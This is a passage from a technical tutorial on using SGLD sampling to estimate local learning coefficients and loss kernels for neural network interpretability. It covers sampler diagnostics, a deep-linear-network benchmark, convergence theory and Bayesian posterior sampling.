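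Restricting sampling to some of the weights changes the quantity being measured. The one-unit network at (3, 4) has an LLC of ½. With the incoming weight fixed at 3, the loss has curvature 9 in the outgoing weight. With the outgoing weight fixed at 4, it has curvature 16 in the incoming weight. The restricted LLC is ½ in both cases, so the two values sum to 1, twice the LLC of the whole network. A network's LLC therefore can't be divided among its components by measuring each in turn, because holding the other components fixed removes any degeneracy that requires coordinated changes across them.

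Freezing one layer prevents it from being rescaled against its neighbour, but the Gaussian is still necessary because the sampled component may have flat directions of its own, such as weights on an input that is always zero. With fewer weights moving, the same γ gives a smaller total distance. At γ = 4,000, the typical distance in flat directions is 1.6 for a head with 10,000 weights and 42 for a network with 7 million.

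Choosing which weights to sample can also remove an unwanted source of correlation. Adam and colleagues found that at some settings, noise in the final layer makes the losses of all images with the same label rise and fall together. They could recover the labels perfectly by running SGLD for 10 steps on an untrained network, so this correlation cannot reflect anything learned in training. They handled it by not allowing images with the same label to be neighbours in their maps. Keeping the final layer fixed during sampling would remove the noise itself, and Adam and colleagues note that methods based on gradients or activations often leave out this layer for the same reason. However, the kernel would then no longer cover the final layer's part in the computation.

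### When the parameters are probabilities

A Gaussian suits weights that can take any real value, but in *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026) study a model whose parameters are probabilities. A Turing machine is an abstract computer that follows a table of rules, each giving the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move. They replace each of these entries with a probability distribution over the possible choices. Each distribution is a point in a simplex, the set of lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. An ordinary machine lies at a corner, where each distribution gives one choice probability 1. Their loss is the average squared probability of ending in the wrong state.

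The space is bounded, so the Gibbs factor can be normalised without a Gaussian. Locality still matters because many machines can solve the same problem. For one simple task, recognising strings that contain an A or a 0, Snikkers and colleagues map 38,019 machines of a restricted type that all give the right answers on a finite set of test strings. If a sampler moved freely among them, we would learn little about any particular one. Their Gibbs distribution therefore includes a prior φ that can favour the region around the machine under study.

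A Gaussian is awkward for this purpose, because the trained point sits at a corner and many steps would lead to negative probabilities. The Dirichlet distribution is a standard alternative that assigns density only to points in the simplex. For k choices with probabilities p₁ to p_k, its density is proportional to

p₁^(a₁−1) × … × p_k^(a_k−1)

If the exponent parameter is A for the machine's own choice and 1 for the others, the density becomes more concentrated near the correct corner as A increases. With five choices and A = 100, the average probability of a wrong choice is 4/104, or 3.8%. With A = 1, all points in the simplex are equally likely and the average is 80%.

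Here A plays the role of γ, but the penalty grows linearly with the error, whereas a Gaussian's grows quadratically. If e is the total probability of a wrong choice, the negative log density is about (A − 1)e near the corner. Suppose a wrong choice always leads to the wrong answer, so that the loss is e². The Gibbs factor alone would allow errors of about 1/√(nβ), while the Dirichlet factor allows errors of about 1/(A − 1) when there are two choices. The loss therefore outweighs the Dirichlet factor only if A − 1 is below roughly √(nβ), so at nβ = 10,000, A must be below about 100.

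## Checking whether the samples are good

A chain that samples badly can still produce a reasonable-looking LLC estimate or loss kernel. The checks below go from those that need only a plot of the loss to those that need extra chains or gradients. Much of the advice comes from Lau and colleagues, who developed it mostly on deep linear networks, where they could compare their estimates with theoretical values.

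### Loss traces

A loss trace plots the minibatch loss at each step. In a good run, the loss rises, levels off during burn-in and stays level. If the loss is still climbing when the retained draws begin, the LLC estimate will be too low and the chain should be longer. Both Lau et al. and Hitchcock and Hoogland discarded the first 90% of each chain in their experiments on linear networks, which gives a slowly rising loss time to level off.

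Minibatch noise can hide an important slope in the trace. At nβ = 72,382, it can shift each point by roughly 320 in units of the LLC, as in the single-batch baseline described earlier. Averaging each half of 5,000 retained draws and taking the difference reduces the noise to about 9. This comparison can reveal a drift of 30 that would be invisible in the plot.

A spike is a jump in the loss that fades within a few steps. It usually happens because the step size is too large for a steep part of the landscape, so the chain overshoots to a high loss and then comes back down. Spikes matter because the LLC estimate depends on the mean loss. At the same nβ, if one draw in 5,000 has a loss 1 higher than the others, the estimate rises by 14. Such a draw is a sampler error rather than a rare but legitimate sample, because at an LLC of 1,000 the draws' losses should vary by only about 0.0004.

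A batch with badly predicted examples can also cause a jump in the loss, which the user can check by recomputing the loss at the same weights on another batch. If the jump remains, the user should lower ε or switch to preconditioned SGLD. Deleting the spikes only hides the problem, since every other step in the chain used the same ε.

### NaN, negative and oversized estimates

When a chain overshoots by more at every step, its weights grow until the computer can no longer represent them and returns NaN, "not a number". Reducing ε fixes this, with enough extra steps to keep ε times the number of steps constant. Averaging only the chains that didn't fail can bias the results, because chains that avoided the steep regions are less likely to fail. A report should therefore state how many chains failed.

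Lau and colleagues list 545 completed experiments on linear networks and mention about 600 in total, including failed ones. The largest networks, with about 100 million weights, have only 54 completed experiments, compared with 93 to 100 for each smaller size. Failures were probably most common at that size, although they also say computing resources limited the number of runs.

A negative LLC is impossible, because the low-loss set cannot grow as the tolerance shrinks. A negative estimate means the draws had a lower average loss than the baseline at w*. The baseline may be noisy, so recomputing it on the whole training set or on many batches is a good first check. If the estimate stays negative, the chain has reached points with lower loss than w*, either because training stopped early or because the chain moved into another region. Running gradient descent from w* without noise helps distinguish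 these cases. If the loss soon falls, w* was not at the bottom of its basin.

If a chain wanders, Lau and colleagues suggest a smaller step, a shorter chain or a higher γ, but warn that each can stop the chain from exploring properly. If the problem persists, they prefer to keep γ between 1 and 10, lower ε gradually and lengthen the chain until the trace levels off again. If the problem is w*, training further or lowering nβ works better. Dropping only the negative estimates from repeated runs biases the average of the rest upwards.

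An LLC also cannot exceed d/2, where d is the number of weights that the sampler moves. Estimates above this limit usually come with spikes, and the remedy is again a smaller ε. But this check is weak for large networks. Lau and colleagues estimated LLCs of about 1,000 for a network with 1.86 million weights that classifies handwritten digits. The limit for that network is about 932,000, so an estimate 900 times too high would still have passed. The limit is tighter when the sampler moves only one component. For an attention head with 32,768 weights, it is 16,384.

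### Agreement between chains

Chains that start at the same w* with different noise and minibatches should give similar estimates. If the estimates differ by more than is acceptable for the application, the chains are too short, or some have become unstable or moved to another region. The individual loss traces usually show which. For the digit classifier, Lau and colleagues ran four chains per network and used the spread as a measure of stability.

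Agreement between chains is weak evidence that they are long enough, because they all start at w* and spread at the same rate. The digit-classifier chains ran for 400 steps with ε = 10⁻⁵. At the theoretical temperature for 60,000 training images, nβ is about 5,450, so the loss has time to affect the draws substantially only in directions with curvature above roughly 0.05. Four chains would all get the contribution of flatter directions wrong by about the same amount.

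A user can check the burn-in by starting some chains farther out, with Gaussian noise of variance 1/γ added to w*. Near a quadratic minimum, the loss in these chains falls towards the plateau, while in the usual chains, which start at w*, it rises. If the two groups reach the same loss, the burn-in was long enough. This check requires a high enough γ, because at a low γ the starting point may be so far away that the chain diverges at once.

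Loss kernels need their own version of this check. Adam and colleagues tracked convergence by using CKA to compare the kernel after t steps with the final kernel. That score always reaches 1 at the last step, even if the chains haven't converged, because it compares the final kernel with itself. A safer check is to divide the chains into two groups, compute a kernel from each, and compare the two kernels and the nearest neighbours they give for a few inputs.

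The number of draws also limits which correlations are worth interpreting. The main Inception-v1 kernel used 7,500 draws, but successive draws resemble each other, so in flat directions they carry about as much information on a correlation as 790 independent draws. The estimated correlation between two images with unrelated losses would then vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.036. Among 10,000 such images, the 30 most correlated with a given image would all have estimated correlations of about 0.1 or more by chance. Adam and colleagues found that the quality of the correlations depended heavily on the total number of draws.

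### Changing the step size

After choosing ε with the step-size sweeps described earlier, the user can estimate the remaining error with one more run that halves ε and doubles the number of steps. For small ε, the finite-step error and the minibatch error are both proportional to ε, so halving ε roughly halves both. The difference between the two runs' estimates is therefore roughly the error that remains in the second.

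In the earlier example of a single weight with loss w², the estimate was 0.486 at ε = 0.0004. Halving ε lowers the estimate to 0.481, which suggests a remaining error of 0.005. The exact average under the localised density is 0.476, which confirms this. If halving ε changes the estimate by more than the user can accept, the next step is to halve ε again.

If the estimate falls when ε is halved, that suggests numerical error. If it rises, the original chains were usually too short, and doubling the number of steps did not fully compensate. This can happen with RMSProp, whose step sizes take time to adjust.

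### The acceptance rate of a Metropolis correction

The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, introduced earlier, accepts or rejects each step in order to correct numerical errors. Lau and colleagues compute the same acceptance probability but never reject a step, so the value acts only as a warning. For a move from w to w′ it is

a = min(1, p(w′) q(w | w′) / (p(w) q(w′ | w)))

Here p is the localised posterior and q(w′ | w) is the probability density of stepping from w to w′:

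q(w′ | w) ∝ exp(−‖w′ − w + (ε/2)G(w)‖² / (2ε))

where G(w) = nβ∇L_n(w) + γ(w − w*). With a very small step, a move and its reverse balance almost exactly and a is close to 1. A low value means that the gradient changed considerably during the step.

They recommend an average acceptance between 0.9 and 0.95, computed on about one step in twenty. A lower average means ε is too large and should be reduced, while a higher one means a larger ε would save time. Their appendix reverses this advice, although the same passage explains that low acceptance indicates large numerical errors. The printed formula also needs care because it uses a step size equal to half the ε of their SGLD update, leaves out the Gaussian and omits a minus sign from log p.

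For a quadratic loss with many directions, the average acceptance is about 0.90 when the values of (εk)³ sum to 1, and about 0.95 when they sum to 0.25, where k is nβh + γ as before. At an acceptance of 0.90, the finite step inflates the LLC estimate by about 0.3% with a million equally curved directions, 3% with a thousand, and 45% with only one. The recommended range is therefore strict for large networks and much too lenient for toy models, where a target of 0.99 would be safer.

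The same calculation partly explains why larger networks need smaller steps. If the curvatures stay the same, the largest acceptable ε is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of directions. Lau and colleagues reduced ε by a factor of 25 from linear networks with about 1,000 weights to those with about 100 million, whereas cube-root scaling would give a factor of 46. They tuned ε once for each size class, but average acceptance varied within a class, and some networks were well below the rest. They treat the LLC estimates from these low-acceptance runs as suspect.

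With a million examples and batches of 500, computing *a* on the full training set once every twenty steps would multiply the compute needed for sampling by about 200. Using the current minibatch for both points adds only about 5%, but the result then mainly reflects the finite step size and captures little of the minibatch noise. Doubling the batch size tests for that noise separately. With preconditioned SGLD, each weight's own ε_i has to replace ε in the formula.

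### A benchmark with known answers

A chain can pass these checks and still give a wrong estimate of the LLC. To test accuracy directly, we need networks whose exact LLC is known, such as deep linear networks. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several matrices in turn, which is equivalent to multiplying it by a single matrix, their product. The loss therefore depends only on this product, and many different sets of matrices have the same product.

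Suppose a linear network has two layers, each a 2 × 2 matrix, and the product of the matrices should be zero. If the first matrix is the identity and the second is zero, the loss rises quadratically in the four weights of the second matrix. The other four weights can change without raising the loss, so the LLC is 2. If both matrices are zero, the network computes the same function, but the LLC is 1.5. More families of perfect solutions meet at that point, and the largest is a five-dimensional family of pairs of rank-one matrices. With eight weights in total, three independent directions lead out of this family, and in deep linear networks the LLC is half the number of such directions.

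Lau and colleagues, as well as Furman and Lau, had already tested plain SGLD on linear networks with up to 100 million weights, and found that its LLC estimates closely followed the theoretical values. Each theoretical value was the lowest LLC of any perfect solution, calculated from a formula that Miki Aoyagi published in 2024. But they sampled around randomly chosen solutions, whose own LLCs may have been higher, so an estimate that matched the theoretical value could still have been too low.

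Hitchcock and Hoogland remove this ambiguity by constructing solutions whose exact LLCs they can compute. They use two kinds:

- **The most degenerate solutions.** Every layer has the same rank as the product of all the layers. These solutions attain the lowest LLC, so Aoyagi's formula gives the exact value.
- **Generic solutions.** Each layer has its own randomly chosen rank. Hitchcock and Hoogland record the ranks of all products of consecutive layers, and from these they work out which families of solutions pass through the point, using theory by Simon Pepin Lehalleur and Richárd Rimányi. The largest family determines the LLC.

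In both cases they begin with matrices of zeros and ones, then multiply the layers by random invertible matrices that cancel between neighbours. This makes the weights more realistic without changing the LLC. For generic solutions, a computer has to find the families by solving a series of integer optimisation problems. The number of families grows so quickly that these tests stop at about 10,000 weights.

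| Class | Layers | Width | Solutions tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 10,000 weights | 2–5 | 5–50 | Generic and most degenerate |
| 100,000 weights | 2–10 | 50–500 | Most degenerate |
| 1 million weights | 2–20 | 100–1,000 | Most degenerate |
| 10 million weights | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | Most degenerate |
| 100 million weights | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | Most degenerate |

For each class they generated 100 problems and ran five samplers over a range of step sizes: plain SGLD, SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning, AdamSGLD, SGHMC and SGNHT. They used the settings listed earlier, with a million examples and one chain of 50,000 steps per estimate. They chose to test more networks rather than run more chains on each. They report the relative error as the true LLC minus the estimate, divided by the true LLC, so a positive error means an underestimate.

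### Which samplers did best

The two adaptive samplers, RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD and AdamSGLD, did best at the most degenerate solutions of the larger networks. Every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but the adaptive ones stayed accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less from network to network. Where plain SGLD was accurate on average, many of its runs had diverged. Its apparent accuracy therefore comes only from the remaining runs, and a careful user would reject that step size because of the divergence.

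Hitchcock and Hoogland also tested how well the samplers ranked networks, by measuring the share of pairs in which the network with the higher true LLC had the higher estimate. In the larger networks, the adaptive samplers kept this share high over a wider range of step sizes than the others did. They began to rank networks well at smaller step sizes than they needed for accurate values. A study that only compares checkpoints may therefore reach the right conclusion even if all its estimates are too low.

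The ranking of the samplers depends on network size. The advantage of the adaptive samplers was less clear at 100,000 weights, and it was smaller at 100 million than at 10 million. At up to 10,000 weights, where the test covered both kinds of solution, SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall. Nobody knows whether they would also do best at generic solutions in large networks, because finding the exact LLCs there would take too much computation.

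All five samplers gave more variable estimates at the most degenerate solutions than at generic ones, but their biases differed. Plain SGLD's estimates were accurate at generic solutions but too low at the most degenerate ones, where raising ε mainly made more runs fail. This may be why plain SGLD looked so good in the earlier tests, where most of the randomly chosen solutions were probably not among the most degenerate.

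The adaptive samplers systematically overestimated the LLC at generic solutions, but only mildly, if at all, at the most degenerate ones. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. The missing drift term mentioned earlier may be the cause. Repeating the test with step sizes frozen after burn-in would show whether it is, because the term isn't needed when the step sizes are fixed.

In the small-network comparison, each sampler's step size was also chosen for its accuracy against the known LLCs. Someone working on an ordinary network doesn't know the true LLC, so it helps if a sampler fails visibly when its step size ε is too large. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD then deteriorates abruptly, with large spikes and estimates orders of magnitude above d/2. AdamSGLD deteriorates gradually, and its loss traces show no clear sign of a problem. This is a good reason to prefer RMSProp for large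 networks, even though the two were similarly accurate.

### An attention head in a language model

Hitchcock and Hoogland compared plain and RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD on their four-layer language model. They tracked the LLC of the second attention head in the third layer during training, using step sizes of 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001 and 0.003. With RMSProp, the LLC curves agreed across more of these step sizes and the loss traces had fewer spikes. When the step size was too large, the preconditioned sampler returned NaN, whereas plain SGLD could return a plausible but inaccurate LLC with no obvious warning.

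This supports the benchmark's ranking, but it measures consistency rather than accuracy, because nobody knows the head's true LLC. The comparison also uses the same four base step sizes for both samplers. Because the same base value gives them very different actual steps, these four values may have suited RMSProp better. A fairer test would sweep each sampler's step size from clearly too small to large enough to diverge. When using plain SGLD, it is worth checking the acceptance rate and repeating the run at half the step size, even if the trace looks clean.

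### What the benchmark cannot test

Linear networks do not contain every kind of degeneracy. Their LLC always equals half the number of directions that lead out of the largest family of solutions, but in other models it can be lower. For example, a single weight with loss w⁴ has one direction leading away from the minimum, so the linear rule would give ½, but the LLC is ¼. Sampling around such a point may be harder or easier than anything in the benchmark, and Hitchcock and Hoogland warn against extrapolating without accounting for this.

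The benchmark also starts every chain at an exact minimum of the population loss. Lau and colleagues partly address this limitation. They also trained linear networks with stochastic gradient descent and found similar accuracy around the trained solutions, but that test used plain SGLD and the less exact reference value.

Accurate LLCs do not show that a loss kernel is accurate, because the LLC uses only the average loss of the draws. Suppose a weight w adds w to the loss on one input and subtracts w from the loss on another. The mean loss stays the same, so this weight adds nothing to the LLC, however far the chain moves along it. The covariance between the two losses should be −1/γ. With the settings of the regression transformers, the variance in a flat direction reaches only about 0.2% of its final value, so the estimated covariance would be about 500 times too small, with no effect on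 the LLC estimate. A test with known covariances, such as one on a quadratic loss with many flat directions, would check kernels more directly.

### A control on an untrained network

Even a correct kernel can be misleading if part of its structure doesn't come from training. The clearest case is the same-label correlation that Adam and colleagues produced in ten steps on an untrained network. The final layer has separate weights for each label, so when noise raises the score for "goldfish", the loss falls on every image labelled goldfish, whatever the image shows.

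The size of the effect follows from the cross-entropy loss. Suppose an untrained classifier gives each of 1,000 labels the same probability, and its final layer receives nearly the same activations for every image. If sampling changes only the final layer's weights, the losses of two images have a correlation close to 1 when the images share a label and about −0.001 when they don't. Losses for images with the same label therefore rise and fall together at every step, so very few steps are enough to group the images by label.

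The remedy is to stop images with the same label from counting as neighbours. After this correction, Adam and colleagues found almost no structure in the kernel of an untrained Inception-v1, apart from a few unexplained outliers. Clusters such as dogs appeared only during training. This comparison is much better evidence of learned structure than a map of the trained network alone.

The remedy does not remove the effect of final-layer noise from the remaining correlations. If a trained network gives some probability to "wolf" for both a husky and a malamute, noise in the weights for "wolf" moves both losses in the same direction. The network did learn that resemblance, but the correlation may reflect only its output probabilities, not how earlier layers process the images. Comparing the kernel with one computed with the final layer frozen would show how much of the structure depends on final-layer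 noise.

The same control is useful for any claim based on a loss kernel. The user runs the sampler and the full analysis on an untrained copy of the network, with the same inputs and settings. Any pattern that also appears in the untrained copy can't be attributed to training without further evidence.

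## What theory says about reaching the target distribution

A convergence guarantee is a theorem that bounds how far the distribution of a chain's draws can be from the target after a given number of steps. No known guarantee covers SGLD around the trained solution of a deep network, and the standard guarantees provably do not apply to deep linear networks. LLC estimates on deep linear networks can still be accurate, so the theory leaves out something that matters in practice.

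Proofs of convergence usually have two parts. One shows that, under mild conditions, the target is the stationary distribution of the Langevin diffusion, which is the limit of the SGLD update as the step size goes to zero. This means that weights that follow the target at one moment still follow it later. The other shows that a chain with finite steps stays close to the diffusion. Some results hold only in a limit. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which estimates LLCs for reinforcement learning agents, cites a 2016 result by Teh and colleagues that SGLD converges to the posterior if the step size decays and the chain length goes to infinity. Practitioners, however, keep the step size fixed and stop after a few thousand steps.

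### What the guarantees assume

Write p for the target density. Many guarantees assume that the gradient of log p is Lipschitz, which means that for some constant α and every pair of weight vectors,

‖∇log p(w₁) − ∇log p(w₂)‖ ≤ α‖w₁ − w₂‖

The curvature of log p then never exceeds α anywhere in weight space, so a single step size is stable everywhere.

Teh and colleagues assume instead that there is a Lyapunov function U, which gives every weight vector a value of at least 1 and helps to show that the chain returns from distant regions. Its second derivatives must be bounded, and for some constant C it must satisfy

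‖∇U(w)‖² + ‖∇log p(w)‖² ≤ C U(w)

A function with bounded second derivatives grows at most quadratically. Under this assumption, the squared gradient of log p therefore grows at most quadratically and the gradient itself at most linearly, which is the same growth limit as under the Lipschitz assumption.

The loss of a deep linear network with N layers has degree 2N in the weights, so its gradient has degree 2N − 1. With one layer the gradient is linear and both assumptions can hold. With two layers it is cubic. For the loss ½(ab − 12)², the derivative with respect to a is 880 at a = b = 10 and 998,800 at a = b = 100, so multiplying both weights by ten raises the derivative more than a thousandfold. The Gaussian around w* adds only a linear term, γ(w − w*), to the gradient, so it cannot restore either assumption.

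Degeneracy can occur without this failure, although Hitchcock and Hoogland connect the two and they occur together in deep linear networks. For example, the loss √(1 + w⁴) − 1 behaves like ½w⁴ near zero, so its minimum is degenerate, but it grows like w² for large |w| and its gradient is Lipschitz. The guarantees fail because of how the loss behaves far from w*, which does not affect the LLC.

### A quartic that overshoots

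Take one weight with loss w⁴, nβ = 100, ε = 0.01 and no Gaussian. The gradient is 4w³, so without noise each update is

w → w − (0.01/2) × 100 × 4w³ = w(1 − 2w²)

From w = 0.9, the chain moves to −0.56, then −0.21, then −0.19, and settles. From w = 1.1, it moves to −1.56, 6.06, −439 and 1.7×10⁸, and by the sixth step its value exceeds the largest number 32-bit arithmetic can hold. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and makes little difference once the chain is outside the range from which it settles.

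The boundary between the two behaviours is at |w| = 1/√(εnβ), which is 1 here. A smaller step moves the boundary outwards but doesn't remove it. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so a chain that ran forever would eventually cross the boundary and diverge. With a fixed step size, this chain therefore has no stationary distribution, even though the target is an ordinary density.

Hitchcock and Hoogland cite three negative results of this kind, all for the unadjusted Langevin algorithm, which is SGLD with the full gradient:

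- Roberts and Tweedie (1996) showed that it fails to converge for a class of distributions in which log p is a polynomial with degenerate critical points.
- Mattingly and colleagues (2002) gave examples without a global Lipschitz condition in which it diverges at any step size.
- Hutzenthaler and colleagues (2011) proved that it diverges whenever the gradient of log p grows faster than linearly.

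A theorem about the average over all possible runs can describe behaviour that no user will ever see. In the quartic example, the chance that the first step from w* = 0 lands more than 1.1 from zero is about 4 in 10²⁸. Runs that do so are more than 10²²⁵ from zero seven steps later, so the mean distance from w* over all possible runs is above 10¹⁹⁰ after eight steps.

In practice the chain starts at w* and stops early. The target has a standard deviation of 0.18, and I estimate from the step probabilities that fewer than one chain in a million would cross the boundary within 50,000 steps. An ordinary chain would give an LLC estimate of about 0.28. The true value is 0.25, and the difference is the usual finite-step error. Researchers have proposed "tamed" versions of the algorithm, which shorten the drift step when the gradient is large.

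### The region a finite chain explores

Convergence might be provable on a bounded region, because the gradient of a polynomial loss is Lipschitz there. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that such a proof would not explain their results, because the Gaussian does not confine the chain to any bounded region. The theorem behind the LLC estimator does not cover the unconfined case either, because it restricts the posterior to a compact (closed and bounded) region.

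A coupling argument could close part of the gap. It compares two chains with the same noise and minibatches, one free and the other confined to a ball around w*. The chains are identical until the free one leaves the ball. If it leaves within T steps with probability δ, the probability of any event over those steps differs between the chains by at most δ. A local guarantee would then need a small δ and a proof that the confined chain converges within T steps. Both hold in the quartic example. For a trained network, nobody has bounded δ or the largest curvature in the ball, which has to be wide enough to contain millions of small movements.

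The second requirement fails for the regression transformers, whose draws are still spreading in flat directions when the chain stops. The distribution of these draws is not the target restricted to any fixed ball, so a theory of the chain's "effective support" would have to account for the stopping time.

### Recent results on local mixing

Another approach is to replace global convergence with a weaker criterion, such as low relative Fisher information between the chain's distribution and the target. This is the mean squared difference between the gradients of their log densities. Suppose a target has two equally deep, well-separated valleys and a chain samples only one of them. The gradients match within that valley, so the Fisher information can be close to zero even though half the probability is missing. *Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo* (2025)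 uses this to explain how a chain started near one mode can quickly produce good samples from that mode, even if it does not sample the modes in the right proportions. *Complexity of Non-Log-Concave Sampling in Fisher Information* (2026) interprets a low value as closeness to a metastable state, a distribution in which a chain can remain for an exponentially long time. This is close to the right standard for localised sampling, since the user does not want samples from the other valleys.

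It still leaves open how quickly a chain spreads along a flat valley. Gong, He and Shen (2025), in *Poincaré Inequality for Local Log-Polyak-Łojasiewicz Measures*, address this for the continuous diffusion when the minima form a connected set S. Their potential V plays the part of the loss, their temperature corresponds to 1/(nβ), and V must be twice continuously differentiable. They also assume:

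1. Around every connected set of local minima there is a neighbourhood where V is three times continuously differentiable and ‖∇V‖² ≥ ν(V − V_min) for some positive ν. This is a local Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality.
2. Outside these neighbourhoods, any point with zero gradient has a Hessian with only negative eigenvalues. There are therefore no saddle points there.
3. Beyond some radius, the gradient is at least a constant times the distance to S, and the sum of the second derivatives grows no faster than the square of the distance from the origin.
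4. S is more than a single point, and its curvature as a surface is bounded.

The temperature must also be below a threshold that depends on the shape of S. Under these conditions, the diffusion's convergence time provably grows only in proportion to nβ, up to logarithmic factors. With separate valleys, it would grow exponentially. The constant of proportionality depends on the shape of S. For a ring, doubling the radius quadruples the time, as expected for a random walk.

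These assumptions allow flat valleys but exclude more degenerate minima. For the loss w⁴, the PL inequality would require 16w⁶ ≥ νw⁴, which fails near zero. Even ½(ab − 12)² does not qualify, because its minima form two infinitely long curves and it has a saddle at the origin. Adding a Gaussian centred on an exact minimum w* makes w* the only lowest point, which conflicts with the fourth assumption. Gong and colleagues say that their analysis could be adapted to one region of a landscape with several regions, given suitable boundary conditions, but they do not work this out.

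*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) allows much more degeneracy. Larsson starts the diffusion exactly on the zero-loss set and lets the temperature go to zero. The loss must be non-negative and real-analytic, which rules out ReLU networks, and the noise must be equal in every direction. He divides the zero-loss set by the LLC and its multiplicity, and derives a candidate for the limiting motion on each part. The candidate is strongly biased towards more degenerate parts. He does not prove that the diffusion converges to this candidate, or that the motions on different parts join into one process.

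The earlier loss w₁²w₂⁴ shows where the bias comes from. At (0, 1), the LLC is ½, because only w₁ affects the loss to leading order. As w₂ falls towards zero, the valley around w₁ = 0 widens in proportion to 1/w₂², so more of the probability lies there. In the cold limit, the density along the valley with a Gaussian centred at (0, 1) is proportional to

w₂⁻² exp(−(γ/2)(w₂ − 1)²)

The widening pulls the chain towards zero, where it reaches points with an LLC of ¼. If γ is below 8, the Gaussian is weaker than this pull everywhere between 0 and 1. At γ = 100, the two forces balance near w₂ = 0.98, and to escape, the chain would have to get below 0.02, where the density is about 3×10¹⁷ times lower than at 0.98. With a weak Gaussian, the LLC estimate from a long chain can therefore describe a more degenerate solution than the one the chain started from, and the move can't be detected from the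 loss because the loss doesn't change.

Two other papers are less relevant here. *Sampling from Constrained Gibbs Measures* (2026) describes fast local mixing in regular models, where the posterior becomes strongly peaked around its mode, typically once there is far more data than parameters. It extends the theory to models whose limiting posterior is partly exponential rather than Gaussian. *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in the Lazy Training Regime* (Oberweis and Cayci, 2025) proves convergence to the weights that minimise the training loss, not to a Gibbs posterior, so its theorem is about training a network rather than sampling around it.

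### Evidence from sampling the whole posterior

Researchers who study Bayesian neural networks want draws from the whole posterior so that they can average the predictions. In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues used full-batch Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses momentum to make long moves, computes gradients on the whole training set, and accepts or rejects each move. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* that such large-scale studies found connections between modes that samplers can exploit. Sommer and Rügamer (2026) note in *Position* that the computation required limited the early work to a few chains.

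Sommer and Rügamer now recommend running many chains in parallel from separately trained networks. They argue that in high dimensions each chain stays in a local region anyway, and that if the step size is small enough, errors from the starting point and from having too few draws usually outweigh the finite-step error. In one of their examples, a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights, sampling reached 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 90% for an ensemble of separately trained networks. They are openly arguing for sampling, and a one-point gain in accuracy is weak evidence that the draws follow the posterior.

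*Approximate Posteriors in Neural Networks* (Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes that localised behaviour is not inherently a disadvantage. Symmetry gives one reason to agree. The units in a hidden layer of 20 can be ordered in about 2.4×10¹⁸ ways, all of which compute the same function. A chain that never leaves one ordering misses almost all of these copies, but this does not affect its predictions. The argument does not cover modes that compute different functions.

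The 2026 paper by Kobialka and colleagues also shows that examining weights individually may reveal little about how the data constrain them. They study a linear network with M hidden units, whose output is the input times a sum of M products of two weights. If the data fix that sum at 1, each product averages 1/M, so with 100 units the covariance between the two weights in a product is only 0.01. As M grows, the variance of each weight approaches its variance under the prior. Each weight then looks as if it were drawn from the prior, although the weights together satisfy the constraint exactly.

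### Minibatches in the acceptance step

Adding a Metropolis correction would remove the error from the finite step size, but computing it on minibatches changes the target distribution. *The surrogate Gibbs-posterior of a corrected stochastic MALA* (Bieringer, Kasieczka and colleagues, 2026) shows that a chain with this minibatch correction converges to a "surrogate posterior" whose statistical accuracy depends on the batch size instead of the full sample size.

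A short calculation explains why. Suppose each example enters the batch independently with probability q, and the batch loss is scaled up by 1/q to compensate. Averaging the Gibbs factor over batches replaces each example's factor exp(−βℓ) with

1 − q + q exp(−βℓ/q)

This factor never falls below 1 − q, however large the loss ℓ becomes, because some batches leave the example out. At β = 1 and q = 0.01, an example with loss 5 should multiply the density by 0.007 but instead multiplies it by 0.99. Over the whole training set, the penalty in the exponent cannot much exceed the average batch size m when q is small. The surrogate is close to the intended posterior only if nβℓ is well below m for typical losses, a condition similar to the earlier rule for minibatch noise in SGLD.

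The chain also favours small batches, because their summed loss is lower. Bieringer and colleagues add a correction term that cancels this bias and prove that the distance between the corrected surrogate and the Gibbs posterior shrinks as the full sample grows. Their theory covers regression with squared loss and a uniform prior over a bounded box of weights. In a simulation with 10,401 weights, the correction clearly improved both the prediction error and the uncertainty estimates.

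SGLD has no acceptance step, so its draws do not come from this surrogate. The result matters to anyone considering rejecting steps based on the minibatch acceptance rate, which takes little compute to calculate and is useful as a warning.

### What carries over to interpretability

The case for local chains in Bayesian prediction also applies to studying w*, and is stronger there because someone studying w* wants to exclude modes that compute a different function. In prediction, missing such a mode may reduce accuracy.

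Good predictions are weak evidence that a sampler is accurate enough for interpretability, where errors in the shape of the sampled distribution become errors in the measurement. Averaged predictions can improve even if the draws vary half as much as they should, but a loss kernel computed from those draws would have the wrong covariances.

Adding more localised chains does not reduce starting-point error, because they all share a starting point. In Bayesian deep learning, parallel chains start from different trained networks, so pooling them covers more of the posterior.

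## Turning samples into measurements of a network

A run produces a table of losses with one row per draw and one column per input. The measurements in this section are means, variances and covariances of its columns. Each can be computed from the invented table below, which has five draws at nβ = 20. The mean training loss at w* is 0.50.

| Draw | Mean training loss | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss on C |
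|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

### The mean: estimating the LLC

The LLC estimate uses only the average training loss of the draws:

λ̂ = nβ (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*))

The five training losses average 0.60, so the estimate is 20 × (0.60 − 0.50) = 2.0. A higher value means random movement around w* raises the loss more. Researchers read it as a measure of complexity, because when a solution stores more in its weights, those weights can move less without raising the loss.

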